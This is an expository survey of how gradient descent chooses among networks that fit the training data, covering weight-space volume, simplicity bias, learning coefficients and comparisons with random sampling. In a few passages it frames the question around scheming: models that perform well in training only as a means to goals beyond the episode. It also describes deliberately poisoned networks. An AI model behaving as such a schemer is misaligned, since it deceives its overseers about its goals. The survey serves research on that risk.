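# Which solutions gradient descent selects among models that fit the training data

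## Compliant models, inductive bias and what a uniform sample would mean

Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process produce one model rather than another when both fit the training data. The data rarely determine a single model, since two neural networks can agree on every training example and disagree on other inputs. Predicting how a trained network will behave in new circumstances therefore requires knowing which of the fitting networks training tends to produce.

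### Weights, loss and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, its weights. An image or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers, the network combines these with its weights layer after layer, and a prediction comes out. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the predictions lie from the correct answers in the training data, and gradient descent lowers the loss by many small changes. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient ∇L, the rate at which the loss L would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weights w a little way in the opposite direction:

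w(new) = w(old) − η ∇L(w(old))

The learning rate η sets the step size. Computing a gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch of examples.

Engineers want a network that generalises, meaning it also gives right answers on inputs outside the training set. They check this on test data held back from training. Failure to generalise is usually called overfitting. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, distinguishes two meanings of that word: fitting the data more closely than one should expect to, and the poor predictions that many people assume must follow. Large networks often fit the data that closely and still predict well.

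In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses polynomials to show how this can happen. If the data points lie on a straight line and the model is a polynomial of very high order, many settings of its coefficients fit every point, but most of them predict badly elsewhere. Adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the order of the term, such as the sum of γʲwⱼ² with γ greater than 1, favors the straight line, because it fits as well as the other solutions and has the lowest penalty. The penalty is an inductive bias, which Wilson calls "soft" because it doesn't exclude any solution. If the points lay on a curve, the same polynomial would fit the curve instead.

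A compliant model is any model that fits the training data, or earns near-maximal reward where training works by reward, whatever it does elsewhere. Badly behaved compliant models certainly exist among ordinary networks. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known experiment in which networks reached zero training error on a standard set of photographs with randomised labels, using only moderately more computation, which shows that such networks can memorise. More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, described in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). Goldstein's team added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out data. The resulting "poisoned" networks got nearly all the training examples right but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing scores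 50%. Ordinary SGD on the same problem reached 98.5%.

Ordinary training also returns different models on different runs. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of cases on which a group's members disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one network design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Disagreement was rarer where accuracy was high, as expected, because models that are all correct give the same answer.

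The safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs*, defines inductive bias as roughly whatever, other than the observed data, makes a learning process prioritise one solution over another. The architecture and the optimiser both contribute to it, and the optimiser's contribution is called implicit bias. These contributions may be hard to separate. After reviewing sixteen papers on the subject, Quintin Pope suspected that many inductive biases come from complex interactions between architecture, training process and data.

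### The three-bit example

The smallest useful case has three binary inputs. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of them amounts to a string of eight bits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Lin, in *Feasibility of Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives labels for five inputs. Written with 0 and 1, they are:

000 → 0, 001 → 1, 010 → 1, 011 → 0, 100 → 1

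Each label halves the number of functions that fit, so five labels leave 256 / 2⁵ = 8 compliant functions. These differ only on the three unlabeled inputs.

| Unseen input | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | f7 | f8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two of these follow rules that a person might well propose: f1 outputs 1 when exactly one bit is 1, and f2 outputs 1 when the number of 1s is odd. They differ only on 111. *Is Learning Feasible?* (Chan, 2020) presents the same two rules in a version with six labels, which four functions fit.

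If one of the eight functions is drawn uniformly at random, it is right on each unseen input with probability exactly 1/2, whatever the true function is, because every row of the table holds four 0s and four 1s. It is right on all three with probability 1/8. More training data does not improve the probability for each unseen input. In Chan's version, the four surviving functions split two against two on each of the two remaining inputs. A larger problem does not help either. With a thousand unseen inputs, the chance of getting at least 60% of them right is below one in 200 million, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its mean). Uniform sampling over functions therefore never generalises, since its expected accuracy outside the training data stays at chance however many labels it has to match.

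*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates a "no free lunch" theorem from the 1990s, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all binary classification problems. The theorem fixes the learner and varies the truth uniformly, whereas the three-bit draw fixes the truth and varies the learner's choice, but the counting is identical. Goldblum and colleagues point out that it is strange to assume all problems are equally likely. Real datasets compress heavily, but at most one random string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more.

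Belrose and Pope apply the count to a real experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits. A function drawn uniformly from these would get a new problem right about once in 20,000 attempts, but the trained network generalised to new problems.

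### Functions, weights and programs

So gradient descent does not draw uniformly over functions. It could still resemble a random draw of something else, and at least two candidates appear in the literature under similar names.

One can draw weights. Mingard and colleagues use the term parameter-function map for the relation between a network's weights and the function they compute. It is many-to-one: a great many settings of the weights compute the same function. Choose a sampling distribution for the weights, typically the bell-shaped one from which training starts. The probability P(f) that a random draw computes the function f is then f's volume, the share of weight space that implements it. Guess-and-check means drawing weights again and again until a draw happens to fit the training set S. It returns a compliant function f with probability

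P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the combined volume of all the functions that fit.

The volumes can be very unequal. In a comment on the essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, drocta calculated some of them for a network with two binary inputs a and b, two weights x and y and an offset z, which outputs 1 when xa + yb + z is above zero. With x, y and z drawn uniformly from a cube centred on zero, the function "always 1" fills 13/48 of the volume and AND fills 1/48. NAND, the negation of AND, must also fill 1/48, since reversing all three signs turns one into the other. If the training labels are 1 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, only "always 1" and NAND fit, and they disagree on 11. Sampling uniformly from the weights that fit gives "always 1" thirteen times in fourteen, whereas sampling uniformly from the two functions gives it half the time.

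Larger networks with random weights also tend to compute simple functions, so a network sampled by its weights can generalise even when one sampled uniformly over functions would not. The distribution of the weights still needs to be stated, because it can change the result. Wilson notes that a high-order polynomial with random coefficients is unlikely to generate ordinary data if the coefficients all have the same spread, but may well do so if the spread is smaller for higher-order terms. The choice seems to matter less for a common type of neural network, for which Mingard and colleagues report earlier findings that reasonable distributions give much the same volumes.

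The remaining candidate is a draw over programs. Write random bits until they form a complete program in some fixed language, and keep the program if it reproduces the training labels. A particular program of length L turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so functions with short programs dominate. The length of the shortest program for f is its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), and the universal prior, which Goldblum and colleagues use, gives f a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. This preference has a provable payoff. For any weighting P fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples,

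true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

If a function with a 200-bit program fits 10,000 examples perfectly, then with P(f) = 2⁻²⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, its true error is at most about 8.4%. Under uniform weights over all functions of N inputs, ln 1/P(f) is N ln 2, and the bound stays above 58% whenever n ≤ N, which is worse than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. A practical drawback of the universal prior is that no algorithm can compute K(f) in general.

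The program draw can also give a different result from the weight draw. If the labels are 0, 1 and 1 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10, OR and XOR both fit. Both have short programs, so the program draw can return either. The two-weight network cannot compute XOR, so guess-and-check on that network always returns OR.

A claim about "random compliant models" therefore has no definite meaning unless its baseline is specified. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint within the circle. One commenter objected that real AI systems do have a definite sample space, and proposed the weights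 of a fixed architecture. The author agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point.

Guess-and-check is arguably the only one of the three baselines that suits a comparison with gradient descent. The two can share an architecture, a starting distribution and a training set, so any difference in what they return comes from the optimiser. The other baselines are also poorly suited to studying short-horizon problem-solving. A function is only a table of inputs and outputs, so sampling one doesn't determine how much computation a model does to get from input to output. Programs can run for any number of steps, while a network has a fixed number of layers, so a trained network could look short-sighted next to a random program for reasons unrelated to gradient descent. From here on, a random compliant model means one that guess-and-check returns, unless another baseline is stated.

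Even the right baseline is only a starting point, because gradient descent can overcome a large difference in numbers. Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example in which one kind of goal outnumbers another by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the options, a hundred steps in the right direction cancel that ratio, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

### Three senses of "short-horizon"

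The phrase "short-horizon" can describe the optimiser. Cook, writing about high-dimensional problems, calls stochastic gradient descent essentially a greedy algorithm because at each iteration it moves in the direction of most immediate improvement. If it moves to a worse network that leads to a better one a thousand steps later, that is an accident of noise or step size.

It can also describe how a model computes. Planning depth is the number of future steps that a model works out internally before it acts. A chess program that examines twelve moves ahead has greater planning depth than one that picks a move from the current position without looking ahead.

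A model's goal horizon is how far into the future its intended outcomes are. The natural unit for measuring it is the episode, the stretch of behaviour over which one training reward is computed. Worries about schemers concern goal horizon, because schemers are models that perform well in training as a means to a goal beyond the episode.

None of these implies another. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces better now, yet it produced people who plan decades ahead. Guess-and-check takes no improving steps, greedy or otherwise, and may still return a model that only reacts to what is in front of it. The chess program that looks twelve moves ahead has a goal that ends with the game. A forester who replants every felled tree out of habit does almost no planning, though the harvest is fifty years away.

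Completing a long task does not by itself show how far ahead a model plans or what goals it has. A model might complete a task of several hundred steps by choosing one sensible step at a time and checking the result, with little planning and no goals that extend beyond the task.

When many models fit the same training data, what determines which one gradient descent returns? Do the models it returns have less planning depth, or a shorter goal horizon, than models drawn at random from the weights that fit the data?

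## How much of weight space each solution occupies

Among the functions that fit the training data, gradient descent may select those that occupy the most volume in weight space. Testing this requires comparing gradient descent with guess-and-check, but one can study the volumes without training a model.

### Why random weights give unequal odds

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the parameter-function map of a neural network strongly favours simple functions. Some other maps give every function the same volume of weight space. For example, a lookup table for seven binary inputs could hold one weight for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible input strings and output 1 wherever that weight is positive. If the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each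 of the 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible functions has a probability of exactly 2⁻¹²⁸.

A neural network uses the same weights for all 128 strings, so its outputs on different strings are correlated. In a very wide network with random weights, the outputs (before rounding to 0 or 1) follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines the correlation ρ between any two of them. If the mean is zero, two inputs get the same label with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. That probability is 50% for the lookup table, where ρ is 0, and about 86% where ρ is 0.9. Strong correlations across many inputs make regular functions much more common than irregular ones.

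Algorithmic information theory, the study of program length, puts a limit on how the odds can fall. As before, K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. One way to write such a program is to describe the architecture and the sampling distribution, and then to pick out f from the functions they produce. An efficient code has short codewords for common functions, about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for a function of probability P(f). If the description of the architecture and distribution takes c bits, then

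K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c, and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

A function that turns up once in a thousand draws thus needs only about ten bits beyond that description. Since K is uncomputable, Valle Pérez and colleagues use the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, and the constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. Their main stand-in is Lempel–Ziv complexity. It treats the function's 128 outputs as a string and counts the distinct segments that a compression algorithm needs to reproduce it. A repetitive string needs few.

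The bound rules out functions that are both complex and common. It doesn't require simple functions to be common, and as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that a map is biased. Evidence of bias has to come from sampling. Even the lookup table, which gives every function the same probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, satisfies the bound, because no string of 128 bits needs a program much longer than 128 bits.

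### Sampling small networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one output. Its neurons applied the ReLU rule, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. They sampled as many as 10 billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probability at rank r was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r). By that formula, the most common function accounts for about 1.1% of all draws. The lookup table would produce it about three times in 10³⁹ draws. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

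Across all the listed functions, the formula implies that volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because a function with a probability far below one in 10 billion will rarely appear in 10 billion draws.

For larger networks, the team estimated volumes with the bell-shaped approximation. The combined volume P(S) of all functions that fit a set of 10,000 training images fell by many orders of magnitude as they replaced more of the true labels with random ones. P(S) gives an upper limit on the expected test error if SGD samples the weights that fit the training data roughly evenly. For handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the limit for one image network was 13.4% and the measured error was 2.3%. A limit of 13.4% implies that P(S) was roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far larger than the probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ that coin tosses would produce all 10,000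 correct labels.

A bias towards simple functions is counteracted by their scarcity, since the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. If P(f) is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If the bias is only slightly weaker, say 2^(−0.9K), the total probability at level K grows as 2^(0.1K). Functions at K = 120 then together fill about a thousand times as much volume as those at K = 20.

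Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by weakening the bias. They took ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs, replaced ReLU with the S-shaped function tanh, and drew 100 million random weight settings while varying the spread σ of the distribution. With a large spread, these networks become chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At σ = 1, the combined probability was nearly flat across levels of complexity, as in the case where the factors cancel. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

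The team then trained the σ = 1 and σ = 8 networks on 64 of the 128 input strings and tested them on the rest. When the target function was simple, the σ = 8 network generalised much worse. It typically learned functions more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 network most often learned a simpler one. Both did poorly on very complex targets. In networks trained on photographs and handwritten digits, a larger σ or more layers also led to worse generalisation. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the volumes while keeping the architecture and training method the same. However, σ also sets where training starts, so it could affect the outcome in other ways.

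### Which components produce the bias

The tanh networks show that the strength of the bias depends on details of the network. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined these details one component at a time. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the frequency of the waves that add up to the function, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well the outputs compress. The three measures agreed closely.

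| Lowers complexity | No effect | Raises complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Width of the layers | Other activations, such as tanh or sine |
| Small weights | Size of the offsets | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | Depth |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying internal signals together |

Almost every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function, at every depth and weight size tested. Complex functions exist in the same weight space, but they require precisely adjusted weights that random draws are unlikely to produce. Multiplying the weights and offset of a ReLU neuron by a positive number rescales its output without changing its shape, which isn't true of tanh. Layer normalisation rescales the signals in each layer to a standard mean and spread, so the size of the weights no longer matters. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output,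 which lets signals bypass the non-linear steps that build up complexity.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies by making its weights the coefficients of a sum of sine waves. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train this network, but its lack of bias made it practically useless. They suggest that researchers have converged on architectures that generalise well, so a survey of popular networks will make the bias look more universal than it is.

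In transformers, the architecture behind large language models, layer normalisation and residual connections lower complexity, while attention raises it by multiplying internal signals together. Transformers with random weights still produced sequences of low complexity, and changes to the architecture altered how complex the sequences were.

In these experiments, however, "simple" means smooth, with little high-frequency content. Teney and colleagues count modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, as complex because its output repeatedly jumps back to zero as the inputs rise, which creates high frequencies. Yet a program for it fits on one line. Evidence that networks favour smooth functions therefore doesn't show that they favour short programs.

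### The learning coefficient

Counting how often each function appears is feasible only for tiny networks. For larger ones, researchers study the region of weight space around a particular solution. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how fast the volume of that region shrinks as one demands a better fit. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out slower-varying factors,

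V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower λ means that more volume remains as ε shrinks. If a network had a single weight w and its loss were w², the loss would stay below ε for w between −√ε and √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. If the loss were w⁴, the limits would be ±ε^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the range for w⁴ is a hundred times as wide as the range for w².

An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2. Neural networks can have much lower values, because many changes to their weights don't change what the network does. In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of scaling up the weights going into a ReLU neuron and scaling down the weights coming out of it. This symmetry is present everywhere in weight space, and Murfet agrees that it would be a boring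 technicality if it were the only one. Other symmetries exist only in some regions, reflecting qualitatively different ways of modelling the data, and can give one solution more volume than another.

The learning coefficient determines what a Bayesian learner will favour. Such a learner starts with a distribution over weights and adjusts it according to how well each setting predicts the data. After n examples with average loss L, it has multiplied a setting's probability by e^(−nL). Around a given solution, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep most of their probability, and they fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ. The whole region therefore has a probability of roughly e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy:

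F = nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose that solution A fits slightly worse than solution B but has a lower learning coefficient:

| Solution | Loss L | λ | F at n = 10,000 | F at n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 10 | 100 + 92 = 192 | 1,000 + 115 = 1,115 |
| B | 0.005 | 30 | 50 + 276 = 326 | 500 + 345 = 845 |

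With 10,000 examples, A is about 10⁵⁸ times as probable as B despite its higher loss. The nL term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the λ log n term grows much more slowly, so B becomes more probable than A at about 43,000 examples and is far more probable at 100,000.

Two solutions with exactly the same loss never change places in this way. If their coefficients were 10 and 30, the one with the lower coefficient would lead by a factor of n²⁰, which is 10⁸⁰ at 10,000 examples and keeps growing. More data can reverse the order only if the two solutions fit it differently.

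The formula is exact only in the limit of unlimited data, and the picture of a basin around a solution may fail when data is finite. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* discusses a theory in which no such basin determines the free energy in the relevant regime. In this theory, to a first approximation, the free energy instead reflects a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron, and each neuron's incoming weights look like a random draw from a common distribution. Vaintrob says experiments confirm the prediction.

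### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid the limit by measuring volume at a finite tolerance. They move in a straight line from the trained weights until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by a set amount, usually an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). All the points they can reach this way form a neighbourhood, whose local volume is the probability that randomly initialized weights fall inside it.

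In the simplest version, Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions, find the distance r to the edge of the region in each, and average rᵈ for a network with d weights. The exponent makes this very unreliable. With a million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average. A few rare directions account for almost all of the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use gradient information that the optimiser Adam already stores to sample flatter directions more often, and then correct the average for the uneven sampling. This raises the estimates considerably, but they are probably still too low, and nobody knows by how much.

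For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated local volume is one in 10^(360,000,000), or nearly twelve orders of magnitude per weight. The volume shrank rapidly early in training and then more steadily. A shrinking volume makes sense if its negative logarithm measures how much information the network contains, because a network that has learned more takes more bits to specify.

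Scherlis and Belrose also trained two copies of ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million weights, and poisoned one of them by rewarding mistakes on held-out data, as in Goldstein's experiment. The poisoned copy ended with the smaller volume, as they had predicted, but its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal copy's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned copy began to overfit. They think poisoning slowed the network's learning at first, and a network that has learned little has a large volume. Comparing volumes therefore helps show which network generalises better only when the networks fit the training data about equally well.

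That final comparison supports the volume hypothesis, the claim that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. The support is limited because a local volume covers only the surroundings of one trained network, whereas the volume of a function includes every region of weight space that computes it. The volume measurements also conflict with earlier measurements of the learning coefficient, λ, for reasons that remain unconfirmed. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance for Pythia, the volume scaled with an exponent of d/2, as it would in an ordinary bowl, but the earlier measurements found lower values. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because their starting distribution cuts off flat directions.

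### From large volume to short program

The negative logarithm of a volume and the length of a program can both be measured in bits. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) examines how closely the two correspond. In the program draw described earlier, a program of K bits has a share of 2⁻ᴷ because any bits after its last one can vary freely. Similarly, a solution has more volume if it leaves more of the network's weights free to vary.

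Bushnaq proves an error bound for networks that resembles the classic one for programs. Take any reference setting of the weights, w\*, and a tolerance ε. Let C be −log₂ of the share of weight space whose predictions match those of w\* within ε on every possible input. Then a Bayesian learner that starts from a uniform distribution over the weights has a total expected error, in bits over N examples, of at most

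C + Nε + (total error of w\*)

The learner averages over all settings of the weights, and the matching settings alone contribute at least 2⁻ᶜ × 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w\* gives to the data. Taking the negative logarithm proves the bound. If C is 10,000 bits and ε is 0.001, the learner does at most 11,000 bits worse than w\* over a million examples, or 0.011 bits per example. The bound also holds when the inputs change, such as from outdoor to indoor photographs, because the matching settings have to agree with w\* on every input.

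So far, C is only a description length in the network's own weight space. A large volume probably also implies a short ordinary program, since a program can simulate the network using a description of the architecture and about C bits to specify the solution. Bushnaq guesses that a precise version of this claim is true, and the derivation of the complexity bound uses much the same reasoning.

The converse, that every short program has a large volume, would also have to hold for a network to have anything like the universal prior. Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network includes polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. XOR is a simple counterexample, since it has a short program but no volume in the two-weight network described earlier.

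The converse seems more plausible for architectures that can run for many steps, such as transformers that write out a chain of thought. These can simulate any program within a limit on time and memory. Bushnaq originally thought this would be enough, but he has not found a proof. The weights that the simulation doesn't use disturb the computation unless they have suitable values. In his attempts, a program of K bits keeps ending up with a share of weight space closer to 2^(−cK), with c greater than 1. If c were 1.5, a program of 1,000 bits would have a share of 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

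In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves an exact correspondence between program length and the size of the weights, rather than volume. The theorem concerns transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, have a growing memory and store their weights at fixed precision. Measured in units of that precision, the smallest weight norm needed to compute f approaches K(f)/log₂K(f) as K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, grows. The logarithm appears because the position of a non-zero weight in a large matrix carries information. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the norm must be about 50,000 units. Since engineers usually train networks with a penalty on large weights, the theorem gives a reason to expect that the best solution under such a penalty has a short program.

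Musat then looked for a similar result about random weights and got partly negative answers. If the weights are independent and the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as networks get larger, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If that number stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. Networks with ever more non-zero weights might still favour short programs in some other way, but this remains an open question.

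A comment under *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, an earlier sketch by Bushnaq, also objects that program length usually enters Bayesian theory through the choice of starting distribution, and that when weights are continuous, this choice affects only terms that stay constant as the data grow. This objection is weaker against Bushnaq's finished argument, where the starting distribution is uniform and any preference for short programs has to come from the parameter-function map. Still, a solution with a longer program could occupy more volume. For example, a network that computes the same quantity twice, and recovers when one copy is slightly off, has a longer description but may tolerate more changes to its weights.

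Trained networks offer some indirect evidence. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* collects cases in which researchers found recognisable algorithms inside networks, including one that performs modular addition using trigonometry. The essay presents the idea that deep learning is a form of program synthesis as a hypothesis, and acknowledges that these cases don't establish a consistent bias towards simplicity.

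The dispute matters for planning depth because program length doesn't reflect running time. In Bushnaq's time-limited version, two programs of equal length start with equal weight even if one finishes immediately and the other searches until the time limit. If networks had this kind of prior, a compact search procedure could outweigh a long list of ready-made responses, and random compliant models might do a lot of planning. In a network that computes its answer in a single pass, the number of layers would limit how far such a search could go.

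None of this automatically applies to gradient descent. Bushnaq's theorem is about a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. One objection in the discussion of *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* is that this local search typically makes gradient descent a completely different learning algorithm. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, for example, Shaw et al. (2026) designed a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

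## Gradient descent compared with random sampling

Researchers have compared gradient descent with guess-and-check at several scales since 2020, with seemingly contradictory results. More recent work suggests that the size of the training set explains much of the conflict.

### The cost of guess-and-check

If a random draw of the weights fits the training data with probability p, guess-and-check needs 1/p draws on average, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. Matching 16 binary labels by tossing coins would take about 65,000 attempts, and matching 32 would take about four billion. Random networks usually do better than coins on regular data, but not by enough to make guess-and-check practical. For 10,000 handwritten digits, the volume estimate in the previous section implies about 10⁶²⁰ draws.

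Volume also limits how badly guess-and-check can generalise. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, find the same basic argument in two papers from 2024. Suppose that the labels come from a target function with volume q. Guess-and-check stops at the latest when it draws the target itself, so on average it tries at most 1/q settings of the weights. A function with a true error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The probability that guess-and-check returns such a function is therefore at most (1/q) × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to a small number δ gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

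true error ≤ [ln(1/q) + ln(1/δ)] / n

If q is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, n is 1,000 and δ is 0.05, the true error is at most about 7.2%. Halving q adds less than 0.1 percentage points to this bound but doubles the number of draws needed to find the target. With q at 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that number is already about 10³⁰, so guess-and-check can be impossible to run even when it is a good learner in theory.

### A million training runs

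In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues avoided the heavy computation of running guess-and-check by calculating what it would return. They compared two probabilities. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD, starting from random weights and stopping once it fits the training set S, ends at the function f. P_B(f | S), where B stands for Bayesian, is the probability that guess-and-check on S returns f.

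In the main experiment, S contained 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, and the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each. Because a function over all possible images is too large to tabulate, the team counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images. This leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit S. To estimate P_SGD, the team trained the network a million times and counted how often each function appeared.

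To estimate P_B, Mingard and colleagues used the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network are jointly Gaussian. In the limit of infinite width, such a network is called a Gaussian process, and an exact formula gives the distribution of its other outputs when some are known. Suppose outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the outputs on a training image and a test image have correlation 0.9. If the output on the training image is 1, the output on the test image has mean 0.9 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so it is positive with probability 98%. With 10,000 training images, the formula uses a matrix of all the correlations. Mingard and colleagues drew a million sets of outputs for the 100 test images from the resulting distribution and rounded them to labels.

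This calculation differs from guess-and-check in two ways. It assumes infinite width, and Pakman and colleagues object that the approximation does not directly apply to practical networks. It also conditions on outputs close to 1 or −1 for the training images, whereas guess-and-check accepts any output with the right sign. In the example above, knowing only the sign of the training output would give the 86% from the previous section instead of 98%. Mingard and colleagues also ran a version that conditions only on the sign, though this required a further approximation. Its results still correlated strongly with those of trained networks, but less closely than those of the original calculation.

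In the main experiment, the two probabilities agreed closely. The same few tens of functions, out of about 10³⁰ possible functions, accounted for 90% of both the SGD runs and the Gaussian-process samples. For these functions, P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The team found similar correlations for other optimisers and for networks that classified images of clothing or film reviews.

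Mingard and colleagues give a heuristic argument, not a proof, for why SGD and random sampling agree. Each function has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it. If the functions' volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, a function with an enormous volume will probably have a large basin too, even though SGD does not sample evenly.

The agreement is also less detailed than one might expect from the number 10³⁰. The team found that errors on different test images were roughly independent, so the probability of a whole function was close to the product of 100 separate probabilities. Much of the agreement therefore arises because SGD and the Gaussian process are both more likely to misclassify the same few images. High-error functions appeared too rarely in training for the team to measure their P_SGD, so it could only conjecture that P_SGD follows P_B for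 these functions.

SGD and the Gaussian process matched much less closely when 20% of the training labels were randomised. SGD's average test error was 13.4%, and the Gaussian process's was 5.8%. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of SGD's. This fits the landscape picture, because with noisy labels no small group of functions has most of the volume, so other influences on SGD matter more.

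Training settings affected the error even with clean labels. When Mingard and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a different loss function, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. They regard such differences as second-order. The differences are small compared with the 50% error of a uniformly drawn function, but they would matter to an engineer choosing between two networks.

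### Guess-and-check on small image networks

*Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a 2023 paper by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describes finding networks by random sampling, or guess-and-check. The experiments used a version of LeNet, an early image network, with just over 10,000 weights. The researchers drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept a network if it correctly classified a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes. The architecture did not guarantee good generalisation, since LeNet could fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images.

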